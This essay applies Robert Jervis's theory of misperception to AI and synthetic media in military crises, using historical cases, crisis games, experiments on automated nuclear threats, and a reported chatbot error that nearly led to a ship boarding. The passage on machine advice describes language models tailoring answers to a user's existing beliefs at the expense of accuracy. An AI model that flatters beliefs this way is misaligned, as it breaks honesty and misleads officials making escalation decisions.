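# Robert Jervis's Theory of Misperception, Applied to AI and Synthetic Media in Military Crises

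## What did Jervis mean by misperception, and when can it cause a war?

Robert Jervis (1940–2021) was an American political scientist who studied how leaders judge other states and why they so often judge them wrongly. He taught for decades at Columbia University and, from 1978, consulted on and off for the Central Intelligence Agency. When he started out in the 1960s, the dominant theories explained the behavior of states by the distribution of military and economic power, and gave little weight to what a particular president or foreign minister believed. Jervis thought this left too much out. In *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, his Columbia colleague Jack Snyder described Jervis's view as a two-step process in which outside events drive decisions, but only through how the decision-maker perceives them.

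Jervis developed the theory over twenty years. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) listed fourteen tendencies in how leaders interpret one another. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) dealt with how states manage the impression they make. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) presented the full theory, and *War and Misperception* (1988) examined how much these errors contribute to the outbreak of wars. Others have done most of the recent work applying the theory to AI.

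Jervis used "misperception" broadly. In his 1988 article, it covers wrong inferences, miscalculations of consequences, and misjudgments of how others will react to one's policies. A government can therefore misperceive without being wrong about its enemy. The United States fought in Vietnam largely because it feared that defeat would set off a chain of Communist gains elsewhere. In Jervis's judgment that chain never came, which makes the fear a misperception of consequences.

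### How a belief shapes the evidence

The 1968 article starts from the claim that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold. They do this more when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are confident. Jervis relied on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards, some in the wrong color for their suit, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to recognize the trick cards and sometimes took them for normal ones at first. Once they had correctly identified one, they spotted the others much faster.

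A leader who believes that a rival state is aggressive may read an ambiguous act, such as an offer of talks, as a trick, because an aggressive state would try tricks. The leader then treats that reading as further evidence of aggression and becomes a little surer, although the offer fitted the opposite belief just as well.

Interpreting new information through existing beliefs can be reasonable, and Jervis criticized other writers of the 1960s for treating it as disguised emotion. Nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a scientist who gave up a good theory at every odd reading would make no progress. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw what he took to be a star in an unexpected place, put a question mark beside the observation, and so missed the planet Neptune. Jervis declined to condemn him for this. Leaders have another reason to resist changing their beliefs, since adversaries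 may be lying to them.

Jervis also thought that scholars had been too hard on the people who turned out to be wrong. Winston Churchill saw the Nazi threat early and Neville Chamberlain saw it late, but both men interpreted German moves to fit what they already believed, and Churchill's belief happened to be true.

Jervis gave no formula for when reasonable reliance on a belief becomes closed-mindedness. He said only that people err more often by clinging to a view than by dropping it too fast. But his examples suggest a working test, which is whether someone counts a fact as confirmation even though it fits the rival view equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic and took the early course as proof, but ships bound for an invasion of Norway would have sailed the same course. In probability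 terms (a gloss, not Jervis's notation), the sighting was about as likely under either plan, so it should not have changed the odds between them.

Hitler's demands followed the same pattern. As long as he asked only for areas where ethnic Germans lived, observers could believe either that he wanted to unite the Germans or that his ambitions had no limit. His seizure of the Czech lands in March 1939 fitted only the second view, and it changed the appeasers' minds. By this test, they were less closed-minded than their reputation suggests.

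Contrary evidence is most likely to change a leader's mind when it arrives all at once. If it comes bit by bit, the leader can explain away each piece. Jervis therefore advised decision-makers to write down in advance what would count against their beliefs, and to keep people around who have a real stake in proving the unpopular view. He thought that only someone trying to show that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice that certain ships with large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba in 1962. That meant their cargo was bulky but light, and so very likely missiles. Such arrangements take time and cause quarrels, and he did not claim that they are always worthwhile.

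### Errors that recur

In Jervis's cases, leaders repeatedly see other governments as more centralized and deliberate than they are. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa acted provocatively on their own initiative while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government assumed that the other's agents were following orders.

Leaders also overrate their own influence when another state does what they want. When it does something harmful, they attribute this to the other state's own motives and overlook their part in provoking it. American representatives who protested to the new Bolshevik government took credit when it changed course, though they knew little about what else had gone into the decision.

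The most dangerous error on the list may be the assumption that one's own peaceful intentions are obvious. When American troops advanced toward the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had nothing to fear, so they concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain the attack. Jervis's 1988 account of this case shows how one error leads to the next, because people who think they are obviously harmless see no innocent explanation for the other side's alarm.

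Leaders also misperceive because they overlearn from dramatic events, especially recent ones they lived through. Jervis reversed the philosopher Santayana's maxim, writing that "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." When Harry Truman heard that South Korea had been invaded, he first thought of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. Anthony Eden had left the British government over appeasement and events had vindicated him, which probably made him readier to see a Hitler in Egypt's President Nasser. Hitler's career does not change the odds that a later state is an aggressor, but it makes people quicker to see it as one.

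Jervis thought that these tendencies together lead states to overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. This claim has less support than his basic claim about beliefs. It rests on an impression from many historical cases, and he conceded in 1988 that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how accurate perceptions are when states get along. In 1968 he had also pointed out that leaders might be right not to correct for the bias, because trusting an aggressor may do much more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

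### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Overestimating and underestimating hostility lead to war by different routes. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could bridge their differences. Each arms to protect itself, and each takes the other's arms as proof of what it feared. The usual example is 1914. In the deterrence model, war comes because an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight. They may encourage the mistake by offering compromises that the aggressor takes for weakness. Here the example is the 1930s. (As a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare points out, the 1976 book speaks only of "deterrence"; the "deterrence model" is a later label for the same ideas.)

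The models imply opposite policies. If a state wants to expand, threats and visible readiness to fight correct its mistake, while concessions reinforce it. If a state is mainly afraid, threats confirm its fear and concessions might calm it.

Jervis came to think that believers in the two models mostly shared a theory of international politics and disagreed about the Soviet Union, including what threats or conciliation would do in that case. In *An Interview with Robert Jervis* (Jervis and Gavin, 2019), he traced the idea to a conference at Berkeley in about 1964, where he heard the strategist Thomas Schelling and the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport speak on deterrence. Someone could consistently think firmness right against Hitler and wrong against a frightened neighbor. So only evidence about the adversary, not general theory, can settle such a dispute, and people interpret that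 evidence through their beliefs.

Jervis advised choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them is wrong. Threats should come with reassurances, so that they do not start a spiral with a state that is merely afraid, and a state that offers conciliation should stay strong enough that an aggressor sees no opening. He contrasted this with the view of Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, that when in doubt about Soviet intentions the United States should build up its arms, because if the Soviets proved peaceful the only loss would be money. That view leaves out the possibility that the buildup itself frightens a peaceful state into hostility. Jervis's advice is sensible, but he admitted that neither officials nor academics had worked out how to combine firmness and reassurance well.

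Jervis also warned against diagnosing a spiral too quickly. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than allow it. Their threats revealed an existing conflict, even though the escalation looks like a spiral from the outside. Even where the contest does create the will to fight, misperception may not be to blame, because a state that has committed money and prestige to an issue really does lose more by retreating.

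### Signals and indices

*The Logic of Images* divides evidence of another state's intentions into two kinds. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on convention, such as a diplomatic warning or a promise, and honest and dishonest states can both send one. An index is evidence that observers trust because they believe it is "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions" (quoted by Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo in the memorial roundtable that Gavin introduces in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*). Snyder matches signals to what scholars now call cheap talk and indices to costly signals, although an index may also be something too integral to a state to fake.

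An index is defined by what observers believe, so it can mislead them, and it can also stop being an index. In the 1988 article, Jervis discussed the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, when the British government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions. A historian had remarked that even the most suspicious minister would have calmed down if he could have read the czar's private telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis agreed, but noted that if the British could read the telegrams, the Russians could use them to deceive, and the telegrams would lose their credibility. In the terms of the 1970 book (an inference, since he did not use them here), a private telegram is an index only while nobody suspects that it is written for outsiders.

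A state can also miss an honest signal. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, President McKinley gave a speech that he thought strongly warned Spain of American intervention in Cuba. The Spanish were worried about American aid to the Cuban rebels, so they searched the speech for that and passed quickly over the paragraphs McKinley considered vital.

### Would seeing correctly have prevented the war?

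It is easy to find misperceptions before a war but much harder to show that they caused it. Levy (1983) paid particular attention to this problem in *Misperception and the Causes of War*.

Jervis argued that a state can lose a war without having miscalculated. It may knowingly risk defeat if the gains from victory are large and defeat would be little worse than the concessions needed for peace. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Had Japan lost, its defeat would not have shown that it misjudged the odds.

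A second problem is deciding what makes a perception correct. A perception can be judged by whether it matched what later came to light or by whether it was a fair inference at the time, and these judgments often differ. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, judged Hitler accurately soon after Hitler took power, and explained that he simply "knew the Germans better" than the military did. It is not clear that he had better evidence or arguments than the officers who disagreed. Probabilistic estimates are even harder to judge, because an estimate that a rival is probably aggressive may have been sound even if the rival turns out not to be.

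The third test is whether the leaders would have acted differently if they had seen the situation correctly. Jervis thought the leaders of the 1930s would have, but not in a way that kept the peace. Britain and France would have fought sooner and on better terms if they had understood Hitler. If Hitler had understood them, he might have found more effective tactics, which would have been worse. Neither side would make the concessions that peace required, so accurate perception would not have prevented the war, even though it is the textbook case of the deterrence model.

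For 1914, Jervis's answer depends on which error one imagines corrected. Germany expected Britain to stay neutral, but would probably have gone to war even if it had known that it would face Britain, France and Russia together. Every side also expected a short war. If the rulers had known that the war would last four years and kill millions, they might still have bluffed or tried a limited war, but Jervis presumed that they would have made concessions rather than join a general one. In that sense misperception did cause the First World War, though the most important error was about the nature of the war more than the enemy's intentions. The case therefore fits the spiral model less well than one would expect from the model's nickname, the "World War I model".

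The political scientist Arthur Stein had made the general point in a 1982 article, which he later expanded. In *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein (1990) complained that writers too often treat the presence of a misperception as evidence that it affected the decision. He called Jervis's 1976 book the most definitive work on the subject, but said that it sorted misperceptions into types without establishing which ones occur, when, and with what results. He concluded that misreading another state's preferences matters only in a narrow range of circumstances, and that it can produce cooperation as well as conflict.

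A small example with invented numbers shows why the range can be narrow. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and restraint while the other side arms at 0. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and arming is worth p + 2, so it should hold back when p is above two-thirds. If p is really 0.9, misjudging it as 0.7 doesn't change the state's choice, but misjudging it as 0.6 starts an arms race. If the state valued arming alone at 5 instead of 3, it would arm whatever it believed about the other side.

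Jervis largely accepted the objection. He cited Stein in 1988, and his own verdict on the 1930s is an instance of it. The objection limits the number of wars one can blame on misreading, but it doesn't affect the account of how people misread. However, the example holds a state's preferences fixed, while Jervis's work on bargaining, as Snyder notes, typically stressed that preferences are among the things most in need of explanation. Preferences can shift during a crisis, and his account of nuclear danger depends partly on that.

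### Nuclear crises

Nuclear weapons should keep most of these errors from causing a war. Jervis compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which any outcome, even surrender, is better than a collision. Each side may bluff and wrongly expect the other to give way, but as long as one of them keeps its freedom of action, it can back down at the last minute when it sees its mistake. Errors as bad as those of 1914 or 1939 would not be enough to cause a war by themselves. The argument assumes that leaders control their forces, which Jervis noted may be hard in a crisis if they have given local commanders authority to fire.

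Commitment can remove the safeguard. A state may deliberately bind itself so that the other side must retreat. This works only if the other side understands the commitment, and states tend to assume that it does. The Soviet missiles in Cuba surprised the United States partly because American officials thought Moscow already understood that such a step was unacceptable. Commitment also affects the leaders who make it. Once they decide that a territory is worth a confrontation, they come to value it more and to believe that their threats will succeed, because otherwise they would have to admit that they must choose between the goal and peace. The public may also become aroused, which makes backing down more politically damaging at home.

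War can also start because a leader believes it is coming anyway. Such a leader sees a choice only between striking first and being struck. Missiles were fairly safe from attack, but by the 1980s scholars had realized that the command and communication systems behind them were not, which might make a first strike look worthwhile. Crisis instability arises when both sides see a large advantage in striking first, so that fear of attack becomes a reason to attack. The belief that war is coming then helps to cause it. To keep the peace, a state has to convince its adversary both that it will not start a war and that it does not expect the adversary to start one.

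Jervis also drew on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer a sure gain of $10 to a 20 percent chance of $55, but when the same sums are losses they prefer to gamble, even though the gamble loses more on average. A leader who believes that waiting will certainly bring disaster might therefore strike first for a small chance of escaping unharmed. The same preference could also lead a leader to wait, if striking first seemed to make retaliation certain while waiting offered some hope of avoiding war. No one knows how far findings from bets over a few dollars apply to nuclear war, and Jervis conceded that very little is known about how leaders would think in such a crisis.

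Jervis did not expect war to start easily. Even in the Cuban missile crisis, probably the closest the superpowers came to fighting, President Kennedy gave war at most even odds, and by war he apparently meant any armed clash, not necessarily a nuclear one. Leaders who constantly repeat that they must avoid war, and rarely talk about striking first, may also find it hard to reverse that position under pressure. Jervis thought even an exaggerated fear of crisis instability could be useful, because it discourages leaders from starting confrontations they think they can control. But the same fear makes a severe confrontation more dangerous once it has begun.

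## Can states misjudge each other's AI capabilities badly enough to fight?

Jervis wrote mostly about misread intentions, but he noted that states also misjudge one another's military strength. With AI, a government can misjudge what a rival's systems do now, how reliably they would work in combat, how fast they are improving, and what the rival means to do with them. Knowing one of these doesn't mean knowing the others. An intelligence service might know how well a rival's model identifies ships in test images but not whether it would work through smoke and jamming, or how good next year's model will be.

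Intentions can matter more than technical questions. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union would go more than he needed a count of the missiles. But beliefs about capability also matter. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, argues that a new technology affects escalation only to the extent that it changes what states believe about the balance of power. If so, an AI system that does very little could still be dangerous if a rival believes it is powerful.

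### Why AI is harder to assess than missiles

A satellite can photograph a data center as well as a missile silo, but the picture does not show what software the chips run or how good it is. A state can replace a model with a much better one without changing anything visible from above. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that existing measurements of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may well disagree about which is ahead.

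Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI system will perform in combat, where the enemy is trying to make it fail. Jervis remarked that only war can determine the true military balance, and this probably holds even more for AI than for tanks. Published scores may also understate a country's capabilities, since developers can keep their strongest models to themselves. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could even enter a confrontation unaware that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its own systems.

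The pace of AI progress is even harder to judge. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade, and a few think it has already happened. An intelligence agency with partial access to a foreign laboratory is unlikely to predict that laboratory's progress much more accurately.

States can also misjudge whether a company's AI adds to a rival government's power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated the work of Google DeepMind, the company laboratory that built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. This fits Jervis's claim that leaders see other countries as more centralized than they are. That view of AI companies has become less mistaken since then, because the US government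 has awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### Fear of falling behind, and overconfidence

Some writers think that a country far enough ahead in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every important contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether this is possible, but argue that a rival who believed it was might attack to prevent it. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a lead of several months could be enough to provoke strikes on AI infrastructure. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that the mere impression that an enemy can locate a country's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

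Underestimating a rival is dangerous because a state that thinks the other side's AI will fail in battle may make demands it would otherwise avoid, expecting the other side to back down. Levy lists military overconfidence and failed coercion among the ways misperception can lead to war.

Jervis argued in 1988 that military optimism is especially dangerous when it comes with pessimism about diplomacy. A state is most likely to strike if it thinks it can win now, it has little chance of a good settlement, and the military balance will get worse. These beliefs are logically independent, but he thought they might be psychologically linked. Leaders who see no good future may exaggerate their chances of winning today, because otherwise they would have to accept that their problem has no solution. Jervis did not discuss AI, but his reasoning suggests that leaders who fear a rival's AI may be too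 quick to believe that sabotaging it would work.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose China and the United States are in a dispute over Taiwan, and Chinese leaders believe an American company is close to building a system that could find China's mobile missiles and submarines. If the United States gets the system and exploits it, China loses 100. If China sabotages the American data centers, it loses 30 from retaliation and risk, and its leaders are sure the sabotage would work. They see an 80 percent chance that the Americans will get the system and a 50 percent chance that they would then exploit it. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 40, which is more than the 30 from sabotage, so they attack.

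If the true chance of the Americans getting the system is only 20 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 10, and correct information about their pace would have prevented the attack. Correct information about the sabotage could also have prevented it. If the sabotage has only an even chance of working, the expected loss from attacking is 30 plus half of 40, or 50, which is worse than waiting even on the inflated estimate of American progress. The attack therefore requires both pessimism about the future and optimism about the operation, as in Jervis's argument. But if the Americans really do have an 80 percent chance and the sabotage really would work, China attacks without having misperceived anything, and better intelligence would make war more likely.

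Now suppose China stops ships bound for Taiwan instead of resorting to sabotage. The United States can send a convoy through or negotiate. If it sends the convoy, it gains 20 if China gives way and loses 60 if China fights. If it negotiates, it loses 10. American officials think the software in China's drones will fail in combat, so they put the chance of China fighting at 20 percent. The convoy is then worth 4 on average, and they send it. If they knew the drones worked and raised the chance to 50 percent, the convoy would be worth minus 20 and they would negotiate.

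But suppose they also exaggerate China's hostility, and expect to lose 30 by negotiating because they think China will only demand more. Then they send the convoy even if they are right about the drones. Jervis thought war was especially likely when a state both underestimates an adversary's strength and exaggerates its hostility. Whether China fights also depends on what Chinese leaders believe about their own drones, and they may be wrong too.

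The example probably makes preventive attack look too easy. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, that sabotage might fail, and that it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. On balance, an attack based on a forecast alone seems unlikely. Fears about AI seem more likely to matter in a crisis that started for another reason, such as a dispute over Taiwan.

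### Two sets of experiments

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran two crisis games to see how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects decisions. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for a fictional Green State in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over one of Green's allies. The organizers randomly split the players into two groups and told only one group how far Purple had built AI into its military and intelligence systems. The briefings were otherwise identical, and Purple followed a script in which it escalated every round.

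In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall pressure they applied, but 60 percent of the uninformed players' choices were mid-level moves to probe Purple, compared with 36 percent of the other group's. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases, and the groups' estimates of nuclear risk did not differ significantly. In the third, Purple struck targets across both countries, including Green's early-warning radars. The uninformed players chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, which they defended as escalating to de-escalate. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about enemy algorithms raise the risk of escalation, but only once fighting has begun.

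This is weak evidence. With 29 players, only large differences would show up, so the lack of a significant effect in the early rounds does not rule out a smaller one. The one significant result among half a dozen comparisons could also be due to chance. Purple's script did not let it misread Green or de-escalate, so the game could not produce a spiral. The game also compared knowledge with ignorance and gave nobody a false estimate, so it tests what people do when they are uncertain, which is only part of Jervis's subject.

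A state might also advertise its AI to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a computer would carry it out. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may well be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but a computer will not take that into account unless someone programs it to. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version the decision stays with Putin, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically.

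In an experiment on 800 British citizens, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 percent, and people thought an accidental launch more likely. A second experiment, on about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer significant.

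The third experiment, on 117 members of Parliament, had the opposite result. Automation reduced their support for defying Putin by about nine points, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Perhaps they were less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or thought a retreat would be easier to justify to the public. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), says simply that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, which is a fair summary of the first experiment but not of all three.

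The scenario also leaves out what Jervis thought was the main difficulty with commitments, which is getting the other side to understand them. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, leaders might have only Russia's word for it, and Russia could be bluffing. Even with the confirmation, between 42 and 47 percent of the first sample supported using force. If a government used force and the system really was on, Putin could not back down at the last minute unless the system had an override. Jervis expected nuclear crises to end short of war because someone could still back down at that point.

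### The bomber gap, the missile gap and China

The United States has overestimated a rival's technology before. In the mid-1950s American officials feared a "bomber gap", partly because the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same bombers past the crowd more than once at a 1955 air show. After Sputnik in 1957 they feared a "missile gap", and forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Spy planes and satellites eventually corrected both errors. By September 1961 the American estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25. Even after this correction, the United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

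The competition with China in 2025 and 2026 has produced surprises, but the public record contains no comparable case, partly because governments keep their estimates secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many investors had underestimated Chinese developers. Some then overcorrected by treating the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had reported for one training run as the whole cost of catching up.

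If Washington is overestimating China, it may be misjudging China's intentions. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the situation resembles the missile gap, although satellite photographs cannot settle what China intends as they settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

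### Will experience reduce the danger?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more likely. He expects people to trust the technology too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments, until eventually their expectations match what it can do. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, trusted new technology too little when they stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. The first stage is the most dangerous, because a military might rely on a faulty warning system or take chances in a crisis based on surveillance that does not work.

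He also argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI, and that AI will not easily destroy that ability. Finding a mobile missile launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can move before the strike arrives. Chinese leaders who accepted this would have much less to fear in the example above.

Horowitz's stages describe how people come to trust a technology they use, and it is less clear that they apply to judging a rival's AI. A state sees little of an enemy's military systems in peacetime, and what it learns about one model may not hold for the next. Experience therefore seems more likely to correct a state's view of its own AI than its view of a rival's. Zatsepina (2026) is more pessimistic. She argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that AI can stabilize deterrence only with transparency, agreed procedures and mutual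 trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. Her argument is conceptual, so it does not refute Horowitz's.

### Would it help to reveal capabilities?

Existing agreements mostly concern accidents and human control. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. These measures could stop an accident from escalating, but they would not show either side how good the other's AI is.

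States have good reasons to hide how capable their AI is. Revealing a weakness invites pressure, and Khrushchev concealed how few missiles he had with boasts that encouraged belief in a missile gap. A state that reveals a strength may frighten a rival into acting before it is too late, and the details may help the rival copy or defeat the system. Spying on a rival's capabilities is also risky. Some of the uninformed players in the CSIS games worried that extra surveillance would push Purple into deploying forces, though they decided it was worth the risk.

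Even a state that wants to be open may not be believed. A government about to make a breakthrough has strong reasons to deny it, and inspectors could not easily tell whether they had seen its best model. Jervis suggested that espionage can help. The Soviet Union had spies with good access to American thinking during and after the Second World War, and he thought both countries might gain if such sources convinced Moscow that American motives were defensive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using mechanisms in AI hardware to assure other states that a country's AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents.

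Patell and Guest consider how the United States could promise not to exploit a decisive lead. Such promises are hard to believe, because a country's behavior today is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, and its leaders will change. But partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. In the example, China attacks because waiting has an expected loss of 40, while sabotage has a loss of 30. If reassurance lowers the perceived chance of exploitation from 50 to 35 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 28, and China waits even though it still overestimates American progress.

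## Does machine advice correct leaders' misperceptions or add to them?

A government's own AI can mislead it too. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was wrong, and its central claim came from a chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, September 18, 2026).

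Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off, and two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials looked closely at the underlying intelligence only at that point, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

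The analyst could have checked the chatbot's conclusion against the intelligence before writing it up, but apparently did not. Expectation may have been one reason, since the United States was at war with a country it had long suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. This is a guess, because Schuler does not say what the analyst expected to find.

The report's format probably did more to mislead the officers. Officers trust a standard report partly because an analyst normally has to work to write one. Jervis used the term "index" for evidence of other states' intentions, but it can be stretched to cover the format, which was an index of the analyst's work until software could produce it without that work. Haste may also have contributed. A ship keeps moving, so officers who believed the report had a reason to launch aircraft before checking the evidence.

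This account comes from four people, whom The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes as anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Only one of the four said that the episode "almost started a war". That is a judgment about what China would have done, and there is some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. A forced boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, though still some way short of a war with China. The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI.

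### How advice can harden a belief

In their introduction to a journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller distinguish automated self-defense from decision-support systems, which gather information or recommend options while a person decides. The chatbot in the ship incident was an improvised decision-support system. The usual worry about such systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it.

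In the error Jervis described, a leader with a strong belief tends to explain away contrary advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Automation bias is a different error and can have the opposite effect, because the leader gives up a belief, perhaps a correct one, when a machine's advice contradicts it. The two errors reinforce each other only when the machine's advice matches what the leader already thinks.

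Language models often add to leaders' misperceptions. Johnson, in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, points to their tendency to align answers with the user's beliefs, even at the expense of accuracy. To use invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival is preparing an attack, and asks a model whether it is. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, both when an attack is coming and when none is, a yes should raise the official's estimate to 86 percent. But suppose the model favors the view the official has already expressed, and says yes 95 percent of the time when an attack is coming and 80 percent of the time when none is. A yes should then raise the estimate only to 64 percent. An official who doesn't know about this bias will be far too confident.

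Asking more systems may not help. If three systems with 80 percent accuracy made their errors independently, three yeses would justify 99 percent confidence. If they all rely on the same faulty report, the second and third yeses add nothing, and confidence should stay at the 86 percent justified by the first. Johnson likewise argues that agreement between systems may reflect their similarity more than the truth of what they report.

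An official can ask a human analyst why they reached a conclusion and whether the evidence would fit another explanation equally well. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer. This didn't matter in the end in the ship incident, because officials could go back to the intelligence itself. It would matter more if a system had drawn its conclusion from thousands of weak indicators that nobody could review in time.

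### "Synthetic foresight"

Johnson's article is the fullest attempt to connect these problems to nuclear crises. He uses the term "synthetic foresight" for AI-generated simulations of what an adversary intends and how a crisis might escalate, and describes three ways these simulations could make a crisis worse.

One risk of machine advice is that unlikely disasters come to seem normal. If a model keeps generating scenarios in which China answers American naval movements with nuclear weapons, planners may start to expect this. Johnson notes that human analysts, by contrast, have often avoided predicting improbable disasters, because such predictions usually turn out wrong and damage the analyst's reputation. So a machine that raises unlikely possibilities could be useful, provided people remember how unlikely they are. Johnson also thinks models will lean toward escalation, because scholars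 write much more about wars than about crises that ended quietly. Jervis made a similar complaint about the evidence on misperception.

Simulations could also make an ambiguous act look like proof of hostility. In 2025, Iran calibrated its retaliatory attack on an American base in Qatar to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognized the restraint. Johnson suggests that an AI system might have classified the strike simply as aggression. He does not test this, though a test would be easy to run.

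His remaining mechanism is a feedback loop in which each side acts on its own forecasts and so makes the other side's forecasts come true. In a scenario set in 2028, an American system estimates an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. An admiral who fears another Pearl Harbor overrules the doubters, and American forces go on alert. A Chinese system then estimates a 91 percent chance of an American strike, China mobilizes its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95 percent.

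This is a spiral of the kind Jervis described. China mobilized because the Americans went on alert, so the mobilization is weak evidence that China had been planning to strike all along. The software in the scenario makes a mistake Jervis would have recognized in leaders, who overlook their own part in provoking others. A system could be built to account for how a frightened China would respond to an American alert, and it might then raise its estimate of the risk of a Chinese strike much less. Johnson wrote this fictional scenario, and a second one about India and Pakistan, with the help of language models. They show how such a loop could work, but not how likely it is.

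### Do trained people defer to machines?

Experiments on automation bias have had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies of people working with AI recommendations, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of those nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers had an incentive to finish quickly, and they made judgments in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts on tasks that resembled their real work found much weaker bias, or none. Much of the effect may therefore come from participants who had little reason to check the advice.

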